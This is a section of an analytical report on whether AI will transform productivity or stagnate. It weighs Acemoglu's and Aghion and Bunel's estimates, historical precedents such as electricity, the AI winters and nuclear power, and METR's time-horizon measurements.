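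They apply the same criticism to forecasts. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 95 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. But the question defined a match by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, so the forecast predicts little about jobs.

This argument is strong against relying on exams but weaker against studies that use real work, such as *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, which also found broad gains. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer trials in which professionals use a finished product in realistic conditions. They say such trials usually find modest gains, mostly from helping workers rather than replacing them.

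### Software engineering as a test case

If AI were going to replace a profession quickly, software engineering would be a likely place to start. AI is very good at it, programmers have adopted AI fast, and few regulations restrict its use. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mass layoffs have not followed. Employment in the profession is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI is slowing that growth by about 3 percentage points a year. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was, though companies may have reasons not to disclose it.

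Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by dividing a developer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and being accountable for it. AI has mainly sped up the building. Studies estimate that developers spend anywhere from 9 to 61 percent of their time writing code, so much of the job would remain even if writing code took no time. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (*Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Persuasion), Narayanan said each part was roughly a third of the work, and that deciding and delivering had grown to fill the time saved on building.

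The example supports their view of jobs better than their view of speed. In April 2025 they judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest. In the later interview, Narayanan said AI was writing most of the code. If writing code is a third of the job, AI took over much of that third within four years of ChatGPT's release. This report counts that as automation whether or not anyone loses a job, and it happened far faster than anything in the history of electricity. But software is unusually easy to automate, because programmers can often test code just by running it.

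Mounk asked why AI could not learn to do the deciding and checking too. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, goes further and sees no reason AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better capabilities alone will not be enough, partly because a person has to be accountable for the result. But accountability depends on what customers, courts and insurers will accept, which can change. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to expect this work to be automated later, but a weaker reason to expect people to keep it forever.

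### Electricity and computers

The case that AI will take decades to spread relies heavily on the history of earlier technologies. Electric power first went on sale in 1882, and most of the basic technology existed by the early 1890s, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*. Yet electricity supplied only 5 percent of industrial power in 1900. Its share rose to 53 percent in 1920 and 78 percent in 1930.

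Much of the delay came from the design of factories. In a factory that ran on steam or water, a single source of power turned a long shaft that drove all the machines, so the machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. Early electric factories kept this design, and their owners gained little. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) dates the gains from the 1910s, when wiring and small motors gave each machine its own power. Owners could then place machines in the order the work required, which led to the assembly line. They also had to hire and train workers differently, because the new layout gave workers more autonomy. Each industry had to find out by experiment what worked. The economic historian Paul David, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that the benefits of electricity were missing from productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first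 central power station.

Steam took even longer. An article from the IMF (2025) cites the historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. At first, too few industries used steam for it to affect the whole economy.

Computers followed a similar pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had bought computers but still had to reorganise their offices around them. American labour productivity grew 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2 percent a year from 1996 to 2007, and 1 percent a year over the following decade. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) doubts that AI will produce even a short boom like that of 1996 to 2007.

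The same history can support a much more optimistic forecast. Aghion and Bunel assume a delay of about thirty years, as with electricity, but they count from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so the gains are due about now. If they match those from computers in the United States or electricity in Europe, AI will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for a decade, leaving productivity 8 to 14 percent higher. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 instead would move the gains to the 2050s. The precedents are good evidence that reorganisation takes a long time, but not of how much of that time has already passed.

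### Whether AI is easier to adopt

AI seems likely to spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed power stations, cables, motors and often new buildings, whereas most people who use AI already have a computer and an internet connection, and they can give it instructions in ordinary language. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, agrees that generative AI does not seem to require huge investments by the firms that use it. As Sevilla and Edelman argue, AI can also write some of the software that connects it to a firm's systems.

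Narayanan and Kapoor answer that giving people access to a technology is different from getting them to use it well. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users tried one on any given day. According to Narayanan's World Bank slides, about 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If it made those hours a quarter more productive, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant access has probably sped up adoption slightly.

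The "thinking" models are also evidence that AI could spread quickly. GPT-5 chose between models automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. One software update removed an obstacle that most users had not overcome in a year, far faster than anyone could have redesigned every factory.

Integration is harder to speed up in this way. OpenAI sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and the firm may not want to share the rest with an AI company. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the cost of not replacing it is enormous. The main obstacles to replacing it are institutional, so an AI that writes better software would not remove them.

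Mounk suggests that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start instead of reorganising later. This is plausible in lightly regulated office work, where a small firm with low prices can take customers from a large one. The forty years that electricity took looks like too long an estimate there. The electricity precedent fits hospitals and courts better, because a newcomer has to follow the same rules as everyone else. Faster adoption also does not guarantee more output. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer filings, neither client is better off.

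### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect over ten years rests on a result called Hulten's theorem. If a bakery spends 5 percent of its costs on deliveries, and deliveries become 20 percent cheaper, its total costs fall by 5% × 20%, or 1 percent. The same reasoning works for a whole economy as long as the changes are small:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving

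Acemoglu starts with a study that rated which tasks AI could help with or take over. Weighted by wages, these "exposed" tasks make up 20 percent of American work. A study of computer vision, the software that interprets images, found that using AI would be profitable for only 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Multiplying the two gives the share of tasks affected:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent

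The cost saving comes from two experiments with AI assistants, in which the productivity of office professionals rose by 40 percent and that of customer service staff by 14 percent. The average is 27 percent. But this is a saving on labour alone, and labour is about 53.5 percent of costs in the affected industries, so the overall saving is smaller:

0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4 percent

TFP therefore rises by 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years. The first version of the paper, which the blog Marginal Revolution reported in April 2024, gave 0.71 percent, which the formula produces if the labour share is 57 percent.

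Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, with clear measures of success. He assumes that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves only a quarter as much on the hard ones. The gain is then 0.66 × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25), or 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative.

The calculation leaves out some ways AI could raise productivity. It does not count improvements to work that machines already do, or faster scientific progress, which Acemoglu thinks is unlikely to matter much within ten years. It also gives no figure for the gains from useful new tasks that AI might create. He notes that some new tasks, such as making deepfakes, could raise GDP while leaving people worse off.

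### A tenfold difference from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel use different inputs in Acemoglu's formula and get a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. In November 2026 the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu co-directs, compared the two calculations in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column of the table below shows what Acemoglu's result would be if he adopted only that row's input from Aghion and Bunel.

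| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's gain with this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because they choose a higher value for every input and the formula multiplies the inputs together. On a logarithmic scale, the share of tasks exposed to AI accounts for almost half of the gap, and the share of those tasks where AI is profitable accounts for another third. Replacing any one of Acemoglu's inputs with theirs would not raise his estimate above 2 percent.

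Their figure for exposed tasks is the weakest. It comes from a study of the abilities each job requires rather than its tasks, and AI can have an ability that a job requires but still be unable to do most of the work. Two studies of tasks estimated the share at 18.5 and 19.9 percent. The figure for profitable tasks has better support. Acemoglu's 23 percent is based on the cost of computer vision at the time of the study. The same study projected that the share would rise to about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, roughly the recent rate for computing, and to about 80 percent if they halved every year.

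For labour savings, Aghion and Bunel add an experiment in which programmers became 55.8 percent more productive, which Acemoglu left out of his main estimate because he doubted it would apply widely. They also use 25 percent for the customer service staff, whose gains grew after the first month. Using the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable for each input, they estimate that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year.

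### Which inputs events have overtaken

Acemoglu's inputs come from research on the AI systems of 2023 and earlier. He allowed for some progress by using ratings of exposed tasks that took into account expected new software built on language models. He also found that cheaper chips or the programmers' larger gains would raise the result to only about 0.9 percent. But his figures for cost savings come from assistants that helped people with short tasks. If AI can do much more than that, his low estimate no longer follows.

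The share of exposed tasks is probably out of date, because AI can now do much more text-based work to an acceptable standard. Korinek and colleagues use 30 percent for 2030 in their middle scenario. The share of profitable tasks is also too low if it assumes constant costs. Raising the profitable share to 50 percent would only double Acemoglu's estimate, to 1.4 percent over ten years. That is still below this report's stagnation line of 0.2 points a year, or about 2 percent over ten years. Also raising the exposed share to 30 percent would give about 2.2 percent, just above the line.

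It is less clear how the savings have changed. An agent that does a whole task could save far more than 27 percent of the labour cost, unless checking its work takes up the time saved. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) describes an estimate that Anthropic made in January 2026 from how people use its model, Claude. Anthropic estimated that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points, or by 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failures and new bottlenecks. It assumed that anyone who uses Claude for a task has already decided that doing so is worthwhile. That is reasonable for those users, but they choose the tasks Claude does well, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high figure.

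Acemoglu has not raised his forecast. In June 2026 he still expected AI to profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over ten years, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he doubted was near. He kept the 5 percent figure in an essay that the press reported in October, though he called it "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. Inc. Russia reports that Acemoglu accepts that models have improved faster than he expected, but thinks his forecast is still about right because few applications are ready for firms to use.

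Acemoglu now gives a different reason for assuming that AI will take over only about a quarter of exposed tasks in ten years. In the 2024 paper, he argued that the rest would cost too much to automate, but in the essay he argues from how slowly electricity and computers spread. Cheaper AI is therefore no longer enough to refute his forecast, which now depends on the same history as Narayanan and Kapoor's. Even so, he assumes that AI will spread much faster than electricity, which supplied just 5 percent of industrial power after 18 years.

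Acemoglu also shares their concern about reliability. He has used Dragon, a program that turns speech into text, since 1997. Its maker claimed that a recent version was 99 percent accurate, but the remaining errors can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every message.

Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to about 2034. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most firms so far use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity appears small. That fits his forecast, but productivity statistics also showed little effect from electricity or computers in the years before each boom.

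## The case that AI will stall and change little

The stagnation view combines two claims, that AI's capabilities will level off and that AI will add little to productivity. Almost nobody holds both, and Acemoglu holds only the second. A strong case for stagnation therefore has to combine arguments from writers who would reject parts of it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe AI's sceptics as an eclectic group, united mainly by doubt that AI can or will live up to high expectations.

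Ed Zitron, who writes a widely read technology newsletter, comes closest to holding both parts of this view, that AI will stall and that it will change little. He has called AI a bubble since March 2024, according to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. In his March 2026 newsletter *Why Are We Still Doing This?*, he argues that AI companies cannot cover their costs and that their customers have no visible return on what they spend. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* quotes Zitron's January 2026 claim that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". By the middle of the year he had admitted to limited improvement, so even he no longer fully holds the view that AI will stall.

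The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus links the claim that AI will stall to the claim that it will change little. In *the ai bubble is all over now baby*, he argues that language models cannot be reliable because they lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things work, and that unreliable products earn limited profits. But this argument is about language models, and Marcus has long urged researchers to try other methods. Yarrow Bouchard focuses more on capability. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032, though AI could fall well short of that and still become far better than it is today.

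### A limit to present methods

A language model learns during training, and after that its internal settings are normally fixed. It can read instructions and keep notes, but it does not get better at a job over months as a new employee does. Critics call this missing ability continual learning, and many doubt that larger models will acquire it.

Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It began by imitating recorded human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Even on the very generous assumption that a professional player needs 23 years of practice, AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. Some top players suspected that it stopped climbing the rankings because people who played it repeatedly learned how to beat it. Bouchard argues that most jobs also change as customers and rivals adapt,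 and that many lack the data to make up for slow learning. Therapists, for instance, rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons.

AlphaStar is in one respect a poor guide to language models, which bring general knowledge to a new task and can pick up unfamiliar rules from a written description. Part of Bouchard's argument is also out of date. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. The following May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry about distances between points. In September another solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, using an approach that human mathematicians had pioneered. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) lists several more results from about the same month.

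An earlier claim of a plateau also proved wrong. In August 2025 the computer scientist Cal Newport told the radio station NSPR (2025) that making models bigger had "stopped working across the board". Four months later, programmers began to hand whole projects to AI agents. In the July podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin found no progress on continual learning that would explain the change. Developers had used more data and computing power, and the models had become less likely to fail at any one step of a long job. Models can evidently keep improving while they lack an important human ability such as continual learning.

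A narrower version of the argument has held up better. Developers can train a model very effectively when a computer can check its answers, as with code or mathematics. But a computer can't check a decision such as which supplier to use, and the effects may take months to appear. Wiblin describes how the company Andon Labs had an AI system manage a café in Stockholm. The system found an electricity supplier and hired two baristas, but it also ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them. In two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Many new cafés run by people fail too, but a person would have noticed that there was no stove. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of work in fields such as product management, the best model met every requirement in only about 3 percent of tasks.

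Wiblin thinks models are improving at messy work, but nobody has measured whether the gap between their performance on messy work and on clean, checkable tasks is narrowing. It is also unclear how much training on code helps with other tasks. The blog Astral Codex Ten published readers' comments on both sides of a related dispute about continual learning. One reader suspected that developers have neglected it because their present approach still works, and that they would turn to it if progress slowed. Another replied that it can't be added to a model that learned by imitation, because the training would have to be different from the start.

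If AI became superhuman at code but stayed poor at running a café, this report would not call that stagnation, because AI's capabilities would still be rising. The economic result could be similar to stagnation, however. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, calculates that automating an industry that makes up a share x of the economy multiplies GDP by at most 1/(1 − x). Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so automating all of it would raise output by at most about 2 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.2 percentage points a year, which is exactly the stagnation line. Barak expects AI to be useful far beyond software, partly because the best coding models come from very general training.

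### Costs that rise too fast

Progress could also stop because each improvement takes more resources than the last. Barak notes that the computing power, staff and money behind AI have all grown exponentially, and that no input can do so for long. Bouchard cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Ord calculated that scaling up this training by the same factor as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a serious obstacle to reinforcement learning, but developers can also build larger models or find more efficient methods.

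Running a model might become too expensive even if training did not. In a January episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) drew on other work by Ord about the rising cost of AI agents. The worry was that models were improving mainly by taking longer over each answer, and so would eventually cost more than the people they replaced. By July, Wiblin had largely dropped this worry. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that on one set of software tasks, AI's cost stayed at about 3 percent of a person's even as the tasks got longer.

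Zitron argues that customers will leave when they have to pay full price for the AI they use. He says a customer who pays $20 a month for Anthropic's Claude can use up to $163 of computing, valued at the company's list prices. He imagines a firm with 100 engineers who each earn $125,000 and use $25 of AI a day. Its annual AI bill would rise from $240,000 to $912,500. The firm's salaries come to $12.5 million, so AI would pay for itself if it made the engineers about 7 percent more productive. Zitron's argument is stronger for the heaviest users. He mentions one whose work would have cost $12,000 a month at list prices, which is more than the monthly salary of an engineer in his example.

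### A halt by choice

AI could plateau because nobody knows how to make it much better, or because governments or AI companies decide not to. The idea of a deliberate plateau became mainstream in the industry in 2026. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that calls for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the speed of AI development. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis want the capacity for a coordinated pause, in case future evidence shows that one is necessary.

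These proposals would slow AI progress or make a halt possible, but they would not hold AI at its current level. In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law that would let governments block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

A deliberate halt would also be harder to sustain than a technical one. Every country and company able to train a leading model would have to keep to it for years, despite a strong incentive to break it. People would presumably stop development because AI was too powerful, which suggests it would have substantial economic value. A ban on training stronger models need not restrict the use of existing ones. Policy is most likely to cause full stagnation if a disaster is so serious that governments both stop development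 and withdraw existing systems from use.

### Why firms might gain little

Checking is the most general obstacle. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes. With AI, the person spends C minutes checking the result and, with probability p, finds it wrong and does the task from scratch. The expected time is C + pT, so AI saves time only if

C/T < 1 − p

Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to review a contract, and an AI gets nine reviews in ten right. If the lawyer can check the AI's work in 20 minutes and redoes the reviews it gets wrong, the average time falls to 26 minutes. If checking means reading the whole contract closely for 55 minutes to find a missed clause, the average is 61 minutes and the firm is better off without AI. A more accurate model leaves fewer reviews to redo, but the checking time falls only when the lawyer trusts the model enough to read less. Retrying does not fully solve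 the problem either. According to Wiblin, the research organisation METR has a rule of thumb that when models complete half of a set of tasks, they always succeed at a third of them, sometimes succeed at another third and never succeed at the rest.

But much work is quick to check. A programmer can run the code, and a shop manager can tell at a glance whether a poster looks right. Firms also tolerate errors from people and inspect only a sample of routine work. The need to check AI's output is therefore a strong reason to expect little change in work such as contracts and diagnoses, but a weak one for most daily office work.

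Legal liability makes errors more expensive. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The sums were small, and neither case stopped lawyers or airlines from using AI. Liability will matter more where a single mistake can kill someone or bankrupt a firm, unless insurers learn to price the risk.

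Public hostility can add to both problems, as it did for self-driving cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion. People who expect AI to stagnate predict a similar outcome for AI as a whole. But Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded into more cities, so public hostility didn't end robotaxis altogether.

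AI might also save time on tasks that firms hardly value. An insurer whose staff write internal memos twice as fast may just get more memos. Zitron points out that even the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who would benefit from an AI boom, complained that no major company had yet reported a large return on its extra spending. But the lack of large returns is as consistent with the slow start of earlier technologies as it is with stagnation. Growing sales are also some evidence against stagnation. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $47 billion in May 2026. Marcus, in *Five signs that Generative AI is losing traction*, took slowing downloads and other data from late 2025 as evidence that interest was fading, but the growth that followed makes that reading hard to defend.

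Revenue is better evidence that firms find AI useful than that AI will keep improving. In *the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, an online debate from May 2026, one participant calculated that three more years of growth at the same rate would take Anthropic's revenue to $9 trillion, and six would take it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times world output. The growth must slow, but the trend alone doesn't show when. It is compatible with a bubble, or with AI that is very useful for a limited range of work, though such work can still be worth a great deal.

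### How the halves feed each other

A plateau in AI progress and weak adoption each make the other more likely. A law firm might try an AI contract reviewer, find that checking its work takes too long, and cancel the subscription. If enough customers do the same, the developer's revenue falls short and lenders refuse to finance its next data centre. The next model then arrives late or not at all, so the firm never gets the more reliable reviewer that would have won it back.

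The sums at risk are large. Wiblin estimates that the industry is spending about $600 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, and that this equipment needs to bring in roughly the same amount every year to earn a good return. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach a combined revenue of more than $200 billion a year by the end of the year. Zitron's *AI is slowing down* (2026) claims that the industry needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. His *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* (Where's Your Ed At) notes that growth in spending on American data centres had slowed for the first time since 2023.

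Investors have abandoned a useful technology before. Krugman recalls in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that telecommunications companies invested heavily in the late 1990s, but the benefits came too slowly to prevent a crash, and a recession followed. The networks remained, and people used them. American labour productivity kept growing quickly until 2007, years after the crash. AI chips will not last as long as cables, though Wiblin says many are still in heavy use after six to eight years. A crash could therefore delay better models without taking away the existing ones.

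The loop is also weak on the developers' side, because a developer that gave up research could keep selling its existing model at a profit. Zitron objects that AI companies make their profit margins look better by leaving out the cost of training. This is a fair complaint about a company that must keep training new models, but most of that cost would stop if progress stopped. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from 38 percent to more than 70 percent in the year to May 2026. A developer that stopped research might well cut its price to compete with others selling similar models.

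### The AI winters

AI has stalled twice before, in periods that researchers call AI winters. Machine translation was one of the first fields affected. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated some 60 Russian sentences into English, and the researchers hoped to solve machine translation within a few years. In 1966 a US government committee found that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding ended.

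Hopes for AI in general were just as high. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British research council that programs which solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Britain then ended its support for AI at all but a handful of universities. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA cancelled a speech-understanding programme worth about $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University.

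The second AI winter began after AI had found paying customers. Expert systems stored a specialist's knowledge as thousands of if-then rules. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. In 1982, Japan launched a national project to build machines that could reason and hold a conversation. But engineers had to write and update every rule in an expert system by hand, and the systems failed badly on cases their rules did not cover. In 1987, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines had become good enough. DARPA cut its AI budget soon afterwards, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its main goals.

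The second winter is the better precedent. It shows that saving companies money does not guarantee further progress, and the weakness that ended the expert-systems boom, failure on unfamiliar cases, is the one Bouchard and Marcus see in language models. The comparison is weaker on funding. In 1974 a few government agencies could end most AI research, whereas AI companies now have millions of customers. Language models also do not need people to write their rules, the expense that sank expert systems.

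AI could stagnate for a decade even if a new technology later revives progress. Fisher and Severini describe the inventor Ray Kurzweil's optimistic theory that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but a new one then takes over, so overall progress continues. Something like this happened in AI, where neural networks succeeded after expert systems had failed. However, 25 years passed between the crash of 1987 and the breakthrough in image recognition that revived neural networks in 2012. Even a gap half as long would last more than a decade.

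### Nuclear power and supersonic flight

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected electricity to become "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power reached about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9 percent. The reactors worked, but in the United States they became more expensive to build as designs changed and safety rules multiplied, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 hardened public opposition.

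Nuclear power is therefore a precedent for weak adoption of a capable technology, and a single accident could easily change the rules for the whole AI industry too. The economics are less similar. A reactor costs billions of dollars, takes many years to build and produces the same electricity as a coal plant, so a country that refused nuclear power gave up little. A firm can try AI for the price of a subscription, and if it refuses, a rival may undercut it. Adoption of nuclear power also varied by country. France chose to build reactors quickly and has long got around two-thirds or more of its electricity from them.

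Supersonic flight is a precedent for the other half, a plateau in capability. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. Only 14 entered airline service. They were noisy and burned a lot of fuel, and the United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land. The last one retired in 2003, and airliners today are no faster than those of the 1960s.

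AI could level off in the same way if customers were content with cheap models and would not pay for better ones. But supersonic flight always takes a lot of fuel, whereas Barak notes that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen tenfold or more a year. The history of flight also counts against the view that AI would change little if it stalled. The number of air passengers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, while the speed of planes stayed the same.

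### AI-Fizzle and its authors

*Five Worlds of AI*, published by Aaronson and Barak in April 2023, sketches five possible outcomes without attaching probabilities. In the mildest, "AI-Fizzle", AI progress soon stalls, which they compare to the history of nuclear power. They suggest that politics might hold AI back, or that the cost of making it more capable and reliable might rise so steeply that people remain the better choice for most jobs. AI would still replace some workers and raise productivity, so AI-Fizzle is not quite as bleak as stagnation.

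Barak and Aaronson have both since moved a long way from it. In 2025 Barak accepted that models pay a "messiness tax" when they go from tests to real work, but he suspected that it shortens the tasks they can handle by a constant factor without slowing their improvement. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reported that capabilities and revenue were still growing exponentially. By September Aaronson wrote that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition, "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. Both have worked at OpenAI, and Aaronson's evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Their change of mind is better evidence about whether AI will keep improving than about whether offices and hospitals will use it.

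### If AI stopped improving tomorrow

The strongest objection to the stagnation view is that AI could change a great deal even if no developer ever released a better model. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and use of the existing models could keep spreading for years, as electric power did. Developers could also keep making the same models cheaper and easier to use. Wiblin adds that at 3 percent of the cost of a person, a model could spend 30 times as long on an important problem and still cost less, although the benefit would vary from task to task.

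The formula that Korinek and colleagues use gives a rough idea of how little adoption stagnation allows. To stay below 0.2 percentage points a year for ten years, AI must add less than about 2 percent to TFP. Take their labour share of 0.6 and their saving of 0.45 per use, and suppose that frozen AI could help with 20 percent of tasks, which is Acemoglu's figure from the systems of 2023. The share of cases in which firms use it, u, then reaches the limit when

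0.6 × 0.20 × u × 0.45 = 0.02, so u = 0.37

If AI could help with 30 percent of tasks, stagnation would require firms to use it in no more than about a quarter of the cases where it could help, even ten years after it stopped improving.

A sceptic can answer that firms have already found the best uses and leave the rest alone because the savings are too small. On Acemoglu's figures, AI saves 27 percent per use and applies to 20 percent of tasks, so firms could use it in about 60 percent of cases before crossing the threshold. Checking AI's work could reduce the saving further. Underuse alone does not settle the question, because firms ignore both useless tools and useful ones they have not yet learned to use. The price of old equipment is more informative. Computer chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, but Wiblin found that the rent for Nvidia's H100, a model from 2022,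 rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

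## Whether AI capabilities will keep rising

Stagnation requires AI to stop improving, but the best-known chart of AI's progress has risen steeply for years. The chart, made by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, plots the length of the tasks these systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It pays people who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one programmer fixes a bug in one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two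 hours long.

An AI system then attempts each task six times. Because models fail more often as tasks get longer, METR fits a falling curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

METR also reports the task length at which the curve reaches 80 percent, which is more useful for work that nobody will check closely. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, success reaches 80 percent when t is a quarter of h, so the 80 percent horizon is 3 hours and the 99 percent horizon would be about 7 minutes. METR does not report 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short. METR expects 99 percent horizons to grow at a similar pace, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have followed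 very similar trends.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR times are new to each task, as a contractor would be. Someone who knew the project might need much less time, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do 12 hours of an employee's normal work. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when the marking covered the whole result and not just what an automatic test could check.

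### The latest figures

Most of the figures below come from estimates METR published in early 2026, when it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's website in April.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
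| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, so the figures in the 2025 rows may be somewhat too high.

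From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days, growing about 3.6-fold a year. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), growing almost sevenfold a year. Since 2024 it has doubled every 89 days, though that estimate uses fewer models.

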